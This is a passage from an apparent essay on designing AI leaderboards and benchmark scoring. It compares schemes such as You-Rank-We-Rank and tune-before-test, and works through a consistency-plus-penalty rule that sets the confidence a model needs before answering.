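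You-Rank-We-Rank is probably the easiest for Arena to try, because it needs no new votes and labs that want to be listed have little reason to refuse to rank their own models. Tune-before-test suits a leaderboard of open-weight models. An evaluator of commercial models can do the most by keeping questions hidden and using a better scoring rule.

A designer could combine a consistency score with a penalty. Suppose a model earns one point on a family of four question variants if every answer is right, loses one if any answer is wrong, and otherwise earns zero. If the model has the same confidence *p* in each answer and its errors are independent, it should answer only if *p*⁴ is greater than one-half. That requires confidence above 84 percent, compared with 50 percent under ordinary net score. If a single misunderstanding would make all four answers wrong together, the threshold falls back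 to 50 percent, so the variants need to differ enough for a model to fail one without failing the rest.
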